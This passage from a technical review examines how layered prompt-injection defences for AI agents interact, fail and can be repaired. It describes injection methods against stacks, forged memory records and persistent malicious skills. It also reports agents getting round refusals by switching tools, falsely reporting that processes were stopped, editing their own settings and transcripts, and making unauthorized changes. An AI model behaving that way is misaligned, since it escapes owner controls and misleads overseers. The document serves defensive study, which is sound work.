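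The joint-failure formula gives the right answer here as long as both miss rates cover the same set of attacks. Suppose half of all attacks are skills and half are emails. The scanner misses 10% of the skills and all of the emails, while the filter misses all of the skills and 10% of the emails, so each misses 55% overall. The product of these rates is about 30%, and adding the covariance of about minus 20 percentage points gives a joint miss rate of 10%. The two defences complement each other well, but only one of them protects against each type of attack.

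Some attacks cross from one path to the other. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data an agent takes in from the tools it acquires, and gives the example of a travel agent that reads a blog post about hotel discounts and then installs a software library the post recommends. A filter on web content and a scanner for new software could each stop this attack, so here their miss rates do combine. But if the attacker can reach the same goal with a hostile web page alone, the scanner makes no difference.

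For miss rates to multiply on both paths, the owner needs a layer that both kinds of attack must pass. A limit on outgoing connections, enforced outside the agent's process, could stop a stolen file from leaving whether the instruction came from a skill or an email. If that limit missed 20% of such thefts, independently of the scanner and the filter, the miss rate on each path would fall from 10% to 2%.

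## Interference: when one defence disrupts another

Interference is a failure that appears only when defences run together. It can happen because many defences change what the next one receives. For example, a filter may edit an email, and a later check then judges the agent's actions against the edited version. Multiplying miss rates doesn't account for interference, because it assumes that each defence works the same way in a stack as it does alone.

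To find interference, a tester has to run the same tasks with each defence alone and with the full stack, then look for tasks that only the full stack fails. This excludes correlated failure, in which two defences miss the same attack, because each would have missed it alone. It also excludes the ordinary build-up of false alarms. If one check wrongly blocks scanned invoices and another wrongly blocks foreign ones, a stack of both blocks more invoices than either does alone, but neither check has disrupted the other.

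*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared seven jailbreak safeguards, tested separately and as a stack, on Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Two of the safeguards, which do more than accept or reject a prompt, together caused refusals that neither caused alone. One adds an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, and the other has the model answer several garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

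The study also reports that stacks let through more attacks than expected from separate tests, but much of this gap may come from chance. Without its strongest safeguard, the stack let through 57% of attacks, while only 47% had beaten all six remaining safeguards in separate tests. Each separate test ran a new random search for a working attack, so some attacks failed by chance. With no safeguard, the search succeeded 74% of the time, but the study's correlation figure implies that two searches would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. This 7-point difference is about as large as the 7- to 9-point gaps the study found for pairs of safeguards.

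In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a sanitizer, which cleans tool results, and a minimizer, which strips unnecessary data from tool calls. GPT-4o completed 83.0% of ordinary tasks undefended, 74.1% with the sanitizer and 70.0% with the minimizer. If the two reductions simply added up, it would complete 61.1% with both defences. It completed 58.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The sanitizer alone stopped every fixed attack, so adding the minimizer lowered completion by another 16 points with no measurable benefit in that test.

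### Sixty-six stacks on the same tasks

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for interference among 13 agent defences. Nine alter or filter text before the model reads it, one restricts the available tools, one checks proposed tool calls, and two clean tool results. Choosing up to four in any order gives 19,045 possible stacks. The researchers picked five four-defence stacks and also tested every smaller stack made by leaving defences out. Including the undefended agent, there were 66 variants.

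The study included 26,222 runs, 22,522 of them with an attack. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked on AgentDojo tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Each variant had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one, and the attack runs were split equally among six fixed styles of injection.

Chen and colleagues measured benign utility, attack success rate, how often the agent finished the user's task during an attack, and how often it changed anything outside itself, such as by sending a message or editing a file. The last measure includes changes the user wanted, so a low figure may mean only that the agent did no work.

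| Measure | Undefended | Delimiters and tool filter | Audited four-defence stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 80.0% | 77.5% | 5.0% |
| User's task completed during an attack | 63.8% | 75.0% | 7.1% |
| Attack success rate | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack succeeded or agent made an outside change | 53.9% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| Average time per ordinary task | 15.2 seconds | 22.6 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
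| Tokens, relative to undefended | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.14 |

The two-defence stack puts delimiters around outside content and limits the agent to certain tools. The four-defence stack combines Spotlighting, which here inserts markers into untrusted text; PromptArmor, which neutralises suspicious passages; TaskShield, which checks whether a tool call serves the user's request; and CommandSans, which deletes command-like text. No attack succeeded against the four-defence stack, but the agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks with it in place.

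False alarms alone cannot explain this. Used individually, the four defences lowered task completion by 12.5, 7.5, 22.5 and 7.5 percentage points. Even if no two of them had blocked the same task, the stack would still have completed 30%. The next table applies the same calculation to some smaller stacks from the full results.

| Stack | Completed with each defence alone | Lowest figure expected from separate losses | Completed with the stack |
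|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, CommandSans | 67.5%, 72.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard, CommandSans | 65.0%, 72.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 72.5%, 57.5%, 72.5% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, CommandSans | 67.5%, 72.5%, 72.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 92.5%, 52.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% |

These are some of the most striking cases, and each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But interference clearly does not simply increase with the number of defences. Task completion was 20% with Spotlighting and CommandSans together, but 52.5% with PromptArmor between them. The tool filter also did better with delimiters than without them.

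Testing defences in pairs is not enough to predict how a larger stack will behave. An agent using any two of PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans completed 50.0% to 70.0% of tasks, but with all three it completed 22.5%. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) describes an earlier method for spotting clashes between defences for machine-learning models, which breaks larger combinations into pairs. The method also leaves out how well the model performs its task, which is where most of the damage appeared here.

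### Where the tasks went wrong

Three of the researchers examined the four-defence stack's 38 failures on ordinary tasks. They compared each failure with runs of the same task under each defence alone and under smaller stacks.

- In 18 cases, no defence showed the failure alone, but their combined restrictions stopped the task.
- In 12, one defence had rewritten or removed information that a later one used.
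- In six, a single defence caused the same failure alone.
- Two were unclear.

Interaction therefore accounts for 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call, in which the model returned something other than the structured request the runtime expected. The 79% figure is uncertain because the undefended agent also failed eight of the 40 tasks, and none of the labels covers a task that the agent would have failed without any defences. An agent can also fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, which would look like interaction.

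Chen and colleagues traced individual tasks through smaller stacks of defences to see how such failures arise, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. In one task, the user wants an exact message posted to the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing defence rewrites the request before the model reads it, changing "can everybody write me" to "could everyone send me". The agent picks the right channel but posts the wrong words. TaskShield lets the message through because it also received the rewritten request.

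Another task requires the agent to add text to a file whose ID is "3". Spotlighting attaches a marker to the ID, the agent passes the marked ID to the file tool, and the tool reports that no such file exists. CommandSans normally leaves numbers unchanged, but it no longer recognises the ID as a number when the marker is attached.

In a third task, the agent has to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters, and this title has seven. When Spotlighting runs first, it adds two markers that lengthen the title to 23 characters, so CommandSans processes the title, treats "Help" as an instruction and deletes that word. The agent then writes " me" in the second file. When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly in all four runs.

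Only the "Help me" failure required two defences to occur. The paraphraser alone would probably have spoiled the Slack message, and Spotlighting alone would probably have spoiled the file ID. In those two cases, combining defences made matters worse because the altered text also caused the next defence to err.

CommandSans can also delete text that other defences add. In a banking task, it deleted all 13 reminders of the user's request that prompt sandwiching had added. In a travel task, it left the delimiters intact around only 18 of 26 tool results.

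This may help explain the results when the researchers added CommandSans to the delimiters and tool filter. Benign utility fell from 77.5% to 50.0%, and successful attacks rose from one to eight out of 240. When they changed the stack to preserve the delimiters, no attacks succeeded, but utility recovered only to 52.5%. An owner who added this third layer for safety would have ended up with a less useful agent and probably a less secure one.

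### Repairs and rules

Chen and colleagues repaired the audited four-defence stack by changing the handoff after cleaning so that each piece of cleaned text kept a record of its source. They left the order of the defences and their decisions to allow or block unchanged. Benign utility rose from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. Since 35% is slightly above the 30% expected from the defences' separate losses, the repair may have removed most of the interference. The agent still completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did undefended.

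Better handoffs cannot restore information that a defence has deleted. In two traces, passing along the source of a text or the details of a tool call did not help, because a filter had already removed the values that the task needed. Together, PromptArmor and CommandSans removed details of an invitation regardless of which ran first. Running both on the original text and merging their edits removed the same details.

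The researchers turned these cases into 11 rules, grouped here by the problem each addresses.

| Problem | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Lost information | Give every decision point the user's original request. Record where text came from. Keep each tool call matched to its arguments and results. |
| Wrong order | Check whether one defence's changes push text past another's length limit or scoring threshold. Test other orders. |
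| Defences that alter too much | Protect IDs, file paths and fixed values. Clean only outside content, leaving delimiters and reminders alone. Check that small formatting changes don't affect exact matches. Don't clean the final answer as if it were outside content. |
| Repeated work | Reuse an earlier decision only if the input, policy and state of the task are the same. |
| Choice of stack | Discard stacks that miss the targets for utility and attack success, then prefer those that preserve context for later checks. |

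Chen and colleagues tested the rules by having Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, repair six two-defence stacks that they describe as unseen. Before repair, the agent completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks. After repair, the agent completed 85.4% when Codex had only the source code, 91.7% when Codex also had examples of earlier repairs, and 100% when Codex had the code and the rules. During attacks, the agent completed 60.1% of tasks before repair and 71.9%, 78.8% and 87.2% in the same three conditions.

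The rules led source code alone by only six ordinary tasks, but by 39 attacked ones. One of the six stacks, prompt sandwiching with CommandSans, was not entirely new, because it appears in the measurements behind the rule for choosing stacks. This hardly affects the comparison, since all three kinds of repair scored the same on that stack. More importantly, no attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the test shows only that the agent became more useful.

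Repairs can also make a stack worse at ordinary tasks. One of the six stacks completed all of them before Codex changed it using only the source code, and 71.4% afterwards. When Codex had the examples or the rules, the stack still completed every ordinary task.

### Attacks designed for a whole stack

Fixed attacks hardly ever beat the best stacks, so Chen and colleagues also wrote attacks for particular stacks, using knowledge of each stack's defences and the order they ran in. They ran 100 of these attacks against each of three stacks, then repeated them without the defences.

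| Stack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | The same tailored attacks without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, tool filter | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Audited four-defence stack | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

Tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both the two-defence stack and the four-defence stack, even though the four-defence stack greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. This doesn't establish that the stacks are equally strong, since each faced different attacks and eight successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. TaskShield and CommandSans allowed the most attacks but also blocked the largest share of those that would otherwise have worked.

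An automated search for attacks, with up to five tries per task, succeeded on one of ten tasks against the delimiters and tool filter, one of eight against TaskShield and CommandSans, and one of ten against the four-defence stack. Its attacks often looked like ordinary data, such as new billing details or an updated contact link. The attack that beat the four-defence stack failed against the undefended agent, because the search had adapted it to the text the defences produced. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar effect when they wrote an injection in Braille. Their sanitizer translated it into plain English and passed it to the agent, which followed it.

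Stacking did better in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest that collected 208,000 human-written injection attempts. The full combination of defences detected 99.8% of attacks, and in the second phase nobody beat the levels that combined all the defences with GPT-4o mini. These figures don't measure the effect on ordinary email, but a stack can be much harder to beat than its individual defences. The failures in *DefenseComposer* came mainly from defences that alter shared text or restrict the agent, so a stack of detectors that leave the text unchanged might avoid many of those failures.

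### Dependence on the model and the tasks

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have superseded, fell to 5%. With the same four defences, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 77.5% undefended, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50.0%, down from 82.5%. These losses are large, but less than half of Gemini's 75 points. Gemini's result was much the same on a second sample of tasks, so small samples do not explain the difference.

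DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had less need of these defences, since only 0.8% of fixed attacks succeeded against it undefended. Adding delimiters and the tool filter cut this to zero but lowered benign utility from 82.5% to 67.5%. That would be a poor trade for an owner worried only about fixed attacks. The defences might be more useful against tailored attacks, but the researchers tested those attacks only on Gemini.

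The tool filter's effect depends even more clearly on the model. *MELON* (2025) tested a tool filter on AgentDojo with three models. GPT-4o completed 66.0% of ordinary tasks with it, but o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B completed only 4.1%, because the filter blocked nearly all their tools. The best pair on Gemini might therefore be useless on another model.

The same stack of defences can also make one model more secure and another less secure. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested agents acting as operators in simulated control rooms. A full set of guardrails lowered attack success on GPT-5.4 mini by 11.1 to 16.7 percentage points but raised it on Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9.8 points. The suggested explanation is that the guardrails respond to structured actions, while Claude Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose. This would explain a smaller benefit for Claude Haiku, but not the rise in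 attack success.

The effect of combining defences also depends on the tasks. Agents protected by delimiters and SecInfer, which checks text by running extra model calls, completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but 5% on a second benchmark, DTap. The DTap tests used a different model and only 20 ordinary runs per stack. Chen and colleagues did not test SecInfer alone on DTap, so SecInfer's own false alarms may explain the low score.

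The 66 variants provide little evidence about whether the order of defences matters, because no two of them use the same defences in different orders. The evidence for order effects therefore comes from individual traces such as "Help me".

### What CaMeL and MELON cost

Some defences change how the agent runs instead of adding a filter. CaMeL separates planning from reading untrusted content. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content. If both runs produce similar tool calls, the content probably caused them, not the user's request, and MELON stops the agent.

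| Defence and test | Tasks completed | Undefended | Cost relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, published result cited in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* | 77% | 84% | Not stated there |
| CaMeL, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% | 1.8 times the input tokens and 2.2 times the output tokens for the median task |
| CaMeL, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0% | 80.0% | 4.86 times the tokens |
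| MELON, its own evaluation, GPT-4o | 68.0% | 80.4% | About twice the API cost |
| MELON, Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 80.0% | 1.32 times the tokens |

The figures come from different models and set-ups, so neither defence has a single overhead. CaMeL's token use also varies widely between tasks. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' token counts, it averages 3.6 times the input tokens and 6.1 times the output tokens, far above the median. In their text, they report medians of 2.82 times for input and 2.73 times for output, which do not match the counts.

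No fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL or MELON in *DefenseComposer*, and neither agent changed anything outside itself in any attacked run. As in the earlier tests of CaMeL, part of this apparent safety must come from the agents not finishing their tasks.

A second defence can also raise benign utility. Adding prompt sandwiching to MELON raised it from 68.0% to 76.3% with GPT-4o, and by 3 to 5 points with the two other models. But in *DefenseComposer*, combining MELON with the tool filter halved MELON's benign utility, from 50% to 25%. Combining the two defences' separate losses would give about 22.5%, so the drop can be explained without interference.

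### Four defences for memory

The defences in *DefenseComposer* act within a single task. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four memory defences cost when nobody is attacking:

- **Sanitization** blocks a conversation turn that contains a typical injection phrase.
- **Provenance checking** blocks a turn that did not come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** asks a language model whether a turn looks suspicious.
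- **A reranker** asks the same model whether to trust each memory that the agent retrieves.

The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the first 150 turns of five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran it three times with no defence, with each defence alone and with all four together.

The stack caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Anomaly detection added 1.5% to token use and the reranker 3.0%, and the full stack added 4.5%, the sum of the two. Accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the stack, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Anomaly detection had blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent stored afterwards. Such differences can easily shift the score. One conversation's score rose by 9 points under provenance checking, even though provenance checking blocked nothing.

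This is limited evidence that defences work together without interfering. Sanitization and provenance checking never acted, and provenance checking could not have, because the conversations do not record where text came from. Anomaly detection blocked only 0.4% of turns, so the defences had few chances to disrupt one another. The study also included no attacks, so it does not show whether the stack protects memory.

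Accuracy also did not capture some of the reranker's effects. Running alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and in an audit, 48 of 50 sampled removals were judged unjustified. Most removals did not change the answer, but a user with harder questions might notice the missing memories.

The study's clearest example of interference was a programming error that Bhowmik fixed before the reported runs. In the stack, each defence wraps around the next, and the innermost one wraps around the memory store. The reranker was written to access the store directly, so it crashed on every question when it was wrapped around another defence instead. It worked alone, so testing each defence separately would not have revealed the error. The crash made this error visible, but an earlier version of the code also treated a failed model call as approval, so a defence could stop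 working while the results still looked normal.

One control can hide another's weakness during testing. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) sent 17 probes to each agent from a single address. In some runs, a rate limit meant to control costs blocked the probes for leaked information, so the agent appeared to be protected against leaks. If the owner later relaxed the limit, the leak could reappear.

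### Adding a layer

The number of layers is a poor guide to how well a stack will work. Chen and colleagues found nine defended variants that no other variant beat on benign utility, attack success and token use taken together, and eight of them had only one or two defences. But when they replaced attack success with the broader measure of outside changes, six of the unbeaten variants had three defences, so the best number of defences depends on what the owner wants to prevent.

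Before adding a layer, an owner should compare how the stack performs with and without it, using the same model and typical tasks, and then attack the complete stack. If the layer causes failures, repairing a handoff between defences may be better than removing one.

None of these tests included signature checks, sandboxes or human approval. A signature check before installation doesn't alter text during a task, so it should cause fewer problems of this kind. But if a filter edits a signed SKILL.md file after the check, the model follows unsigned instructions. If the filter edits the file before the check, the signature no longer matches and the runtime should reject the skill.

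A sandbox could block a filter's connection to its own model. If the filter's code treats the failed call as approval, hostile text would pass unchecked. An owner who is shown a paraphrased request or a cleaned message may approve something different from what the agent will send. Defences can also help each other, as when sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts. How often defences interfere with each other in working agents is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the failure rates of text filters and action checks.

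## Coordination: what the layers must share

Several of the failures above happened because one layer lacked information that another part of the system had. TaskShield approved the wrong Slack message because it received a paraphrase of the user's request. An integrity check passes a hostile memory entry that the agent wrote itself, because the check has no record of where the agent got the text. Passing information between filters more effectively fixes some of these cases within a single task. A full stack also has to carry information from the registry to the runtime, and from one session to later ones.

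### Six requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Provenance survives every change to a text | An outsider's sentence becomes the owner's standing instruction |
| Each check receives the user's original request | A check approves an action that serves a distorted request |
| Installed content matches reviewed content | An update inherits the approval given to an earlier version |
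| Declared capabilities become enforced limits | A skill uses powers that its listing doesn't mention |
| Something outside the model checks every consequential action | An agent completes a refused action through another tool |
| The agent cannot edit its security settings or logs | A hijacked agent removes its own restrictions |

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for several of these. It reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all using the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in containers with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed whether the runtime would block an action regardless of what the model decided.

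In all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file did not remove the text from the session's transcript. The researchers also added forged records to saved sessions, and each product loaded them as messages from the user in eight out of eight runs. The products ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not where it came from. Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, which a hijacked agent may have.

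Tracking provenance is hard when the model rewrites text. A runtime can label a sentence it copies, but if the model summarises a skill, an email and the user's request together, the runtime can't tell which source produced which sentence. The cautious solution is to give the summary the label of its least trusted source. In a long session, nearly everything the agent writes would then count as untrusted, including the owner's preferences. The runtime could limit this by copying the owner's statements word for word, without involving the model, and by starting a fresh session for unrelated work.

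The user's request can also get lost in a long session. When the context fills up, the runtime replaces older text with a summary, and *Ring-0 by Default* cites research in which such summaries omitted standing constraints. The runtime should store the request separately and give every check the original. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints, which would reveal any alteration.

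To ensure that installed content matches reviewed content, approvals need to cover the content itself. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the open standard for skills, which Anthropic released in December 2025 and the Agentic AI Foundation now maintains. Under this standard, approval attaches to a skill's identity, so a modified skill keeps the approval that the owner gave to the original. Li, Wu and colleagues propose tying approval to a hash of the content. To avoid making owners approve every update, they suggest asking again only when a change passes some threshold. That threshold would need to be based on behaviour rather than length, because researchers have redirected an agent with three lines of text. A hash also doesn't cover pages that a skill links to. AIR scanned 142,836 skills and found that about one in eight referred to outside instructions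 that it had no basis for trusting.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* uses set notation to describe the problem with capabilities. Let 𝒜 be all the actions available to the agent, and let 𝒟ᵢ be the actions that skill i declares. The owner appears to approve 𝒟ᵢ, but installation grants 𝒜, so the skill can use everything in 𝒜 \ 𝒟ᵢ without the owner's knowledge. The standard has an optional field where authors can list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't specify what a runtime must do with the list. Claude Code applies it when authorizing tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. A reviewer could therefore test a skill under restrictions that don't apply when somebody runs it in a different runtime.

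The case for checks outside the model goes back to James Anderson's 1972 criteria for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering, and simple enough to verify. A rule in the prompt meets none of these criteria, because the model may not follow it, injected text may override it, and nobody can verify how the model will apply it.

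A check outside the model can be bypassed if it covers only one tool. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace, even with permission prompts bypassed. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A check can also fail if it runs only at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate guide warns that attackers can then exploit an old "allow" decision, and recommends checking permissions for each request.

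When prompts were bypassed, all three agents could also edit their own settings files, although the researchers did not test whether the products adopted the changes. Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, which makes those transcripts unreliable as evidence after an attack. The guide recommends that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency likewise advises designers to prevent agents from assigning themselves access. The operating system can enforce these limits. For example, the tool nono restricts the agent's process at launch in a way the model cannot override, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

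### When the layers disagree

Suppose the scanner found nothing wrong with the invoice skill. The owner's policy forbids sending files to anyone outside the supplier register, but the owner clicks "allow" when the agent asks to do so. The policy should prevail. A clean scan isn't permission to send a file, and the owner decided to click "allow" in seconds, possibly under the attacker's influence, but had time to think when writing the policy.

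An owner who wants an exception can amend the policy through a settings page that the agent cannot reach. This keeps the owner in charge but makes an override deliberate. In a company, an administrator may own the policy, and an employee's click should not change it. The Australian Signals Directorate guide similarly says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

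The simplest general rule is that the strictest answer applies, so "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". This works only if denials are usually right. If every scanner warning counted as a denial, SkillSpector alone would block nearly half of ClawHub's skills. A check that is often wrong should therefore be allowed to trigger a question but not a denial. Denials suit exact rules, such as one that protects the tax folder. Even these rules should be amendable, because a "never" rule can block an action that a task requires, as in Yan's experiment.

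A denial also has to block the effect of the refused action, whichever tool the agent uses. In one experiment, Claude Code's reviewing model wrongly refused an action on a harmless test file and told the agent it could try another tool. If the refusal had been correct, the same advice would have helped the agent get around it.

Designers must also decide whether an action stops (failing closed) or goes ahead (failing open) when a check gives no answer. *Ring-0 by Default* tested the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections. Both failed closed every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

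The right choice depends on the action. For example, the owner might ask the agent to move a meeting that starts in ten minutes and to pay a supplier whose bank account has changed.

| Rule | Moving the meeting | Paying the new account |
|---|---|---|
| Denials are final | If the rule is badly written, the owner has to move the meeting by hand | The payment waits until someone verifies the account and amends the rule |
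| The owner can override | The meeting moves, and the owner can move it back | A tired or misled owner may send money that nobody can recover |
| Checks fail closed | Retries may use up much of the ten minutes | The payment may be late |
| Checks fail open | The meeting moves unchecked, with little at stake | An attacker who can crash the check gets the payment through |

Whether the owner can undo an action therefore matters more than how urgent it is. The calendar can reasonably allow overrides and fail open, but the payment should do neither. Claims of urgency from outside should not loosen a rule, because fraudsters often set deadlines. If a payment can't wait, the owner can log in to the bank and make it without the agent. An unattended agent has no such alternative, so strict rules are a bigger drawback there.

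An agent can respond safely to a failed check without stopping completely. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it could fall back to read-only access or cached tools, with a person deciding on critical and irreversible steps. The invoice agent could then keep reading and sorting emails while its payment check was down.

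### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) links the layers by limiting which powers an agent may combine. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that a serious prompt injection usually needs all three. The attacker's text enters through [A], the agent reaches something valuable through [B], and the damage happens through [C]. The invoice agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails [A], can open the tax folder [B] and can send messages [C].

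Removing any one property breaks the chain, and a different kind of defence can remove each one. A filter that admits only mail from trusted senders removes [A]. A sandbox without private files removes [B]. Restricting messages to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft, controls [C]. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

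An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. The text it read would still be in its context, but it could no longer send anything out.

Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule either limits what an agent can do or shifts the burden to the user, and that relying on users fails. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's test support this concern. However, the rule also shows which actions need a person's attention. An owner who must approve only outgoing messages in sessions that combine private data with outside text will see fewer prompts than one who approves every command.

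Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. An invoice with the wrong account number could still mislead an agent that only prepares payments for the owner to approve.

Memory creates another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. An agent could read a hostile email on Monday, save a note, and load that note on Thursday in a session with private data and permission to send messages. The note should still count as untrustworthy input, but the runtime can treat it that way only if the provenance record has survived. If the text of third-party skills also counts as untrustworthy, most OpenClaw installations have [A] from the start of every session.

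### Few defences or overlapping ones

Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, argue against putting a defence at every point where an attack might enter. They say this is costly and fragile, slows the agent down, and can give a false sense of security. They recommend that developers first attack the agent in a sandbox, then place defences around the parts that prove most vulnerable.

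They tried this on NVIDIA's research assistant, which summarises sources and refines the result into a report. Attacks hidden in source documents weakened as they passed through these steps, with the average risk score falling from 0.38 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful requests from users did not weaken (0.42 to 0.44), so the researchers concentrated on those. Safety rules in the prompts and one small guard model cut the success rate of 2,200 such requests from 24.0% to 3.7%.

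This shows that a few well-placed defences can achieve a lot against one kind of threat. It is weak evidence about malicious skills or stolen files, because the attacks in that test were users' requests for harmful content and the assistant's tools could only search. In an earlier test, prompt rules alone halved the risk from four attacks hidden in documents, but each attack still succeeded at least once.

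The Australian Signals Directorate guide recommends overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. Ghosh and colleagues partly agree, since they also call for defence in depth, including checks on the form of tool calls and sandboxes for risky tools. The interference results suggest a way to reconcile the two positions. Defences that rewrite text should be few, because each may damage what the next one needs, while access limits and logs can cover every path without changing the text. An owner who chooses defences by testing also has to repeat the tests when the agent changes, which in an open ecosystem can happen whenever someone installs or updates a skill.

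### Who controls which layer

One company can enforce all six requirements in a closed product, but an open ecosystem divides the work among parties that may have no contract with one another.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The skill's text, scripts and updates | Make a runtime enforce the limits it declares |
| Registry | Listings, scans and publisher accounts | Remove copies that people have installed |
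| Runtime maker | Permission checks, memory and logs | Know what a reviewer approved, unless the registry supplies it |
| Model developer | How readily the model follows stray instructions | Enforce an owner's policy on files and recipients |
| User | What to install, connect and allow | Inspect every update or repair the other layers |

Some registries control even less. Those studied in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) mainly index skills from public repositories without vetting them centrally.

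Standards could connect these parties, but the skills standard covers only some of what they need to exchange. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, registries could require publishers to sign skills without changing the standard, and one curated registry already scans and signs them. Binding lists of capabilities, approval tied to a hash and a channel for revocation would all require changes to the standard. The Australian Signals Directorate guide also describes the standards relevant to agent security as immature.

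The guide recommends that organisations fill many of these gaps themselves by giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a trusted registry of agents, refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and limiting tools to approved versions. Today's coding agents act with the user's full authority. A separate identity would let a mail provider cut off an agent without locking out its owner.

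A company's IT department can do this work, but someone running OpenClaw at home probably can't. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve their actions. Giving an agent access to both a mailbox and a tax folder would probably go against that advice.

### Revoking a bad skill

A publisher can withdraw a skill, a registry can delist it, and a user can uninstall it, but none of these actions automatically triggers the others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a malicious skill on Skills.sh that gathered more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The platforms removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of being notified, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that mirrored the listing, and on users' machines. A faster response would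 not have reached those copies, because the skills framework has no way to pass a revocation on to them.

The registry may also remove only some of the malicious skills. When *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) was published, 8 of the 76 malicious skills it had confirmed were still available on ClawHub.

A revocation channel could work like a product recall. The registry would publish a signed list of the hashes of bad skills, and each runtime would check the list before loading a skill. If the skill was listed, the runtime could disable it and tell the agent's owner when the agent last used it. An attacker could evade a list of hashes by changing one character in a skill. Listing publishers as well would help, because malicious skills often come from a few accounts. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills examined in *MalSkillBench* (2026).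 But revoking every skill from an account could punish an honest publisher whose account was stolen, so a runtime might suspend those skills until the agent's owner decides what to do with them.

Uninstalling a skill may not end the attack. *MalSkillBench* describes malicious skills that need to be used only once to make every later session fetch and run the attacker's code. *OBLIVION* (2026) warns that an agent may be able to rebuild a revoked skill from old transcripts, cached files, stored memories or draft registry entries.

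Agents may also fail to stop their background processes. When Claude Code tried to stop a task in the *Ring-0* experiments, it reported success but left the process running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them. An owner should therefore end the agent's processes from outside and withdraw its credentials before cleaning up files.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) shows how much a clean-up can miss. An agent made unauthorized changes after reading ordinary content, with no attacker involved. Eighteen hours later, an oversight agent had removed the unwanted software package, and the first agent had acknowledged a new policy against such changes. But 107 unwanted skill directories remained, and a damaged index still omitted the 17 original skills. Only a full review, completed after three days, found and repaired both.

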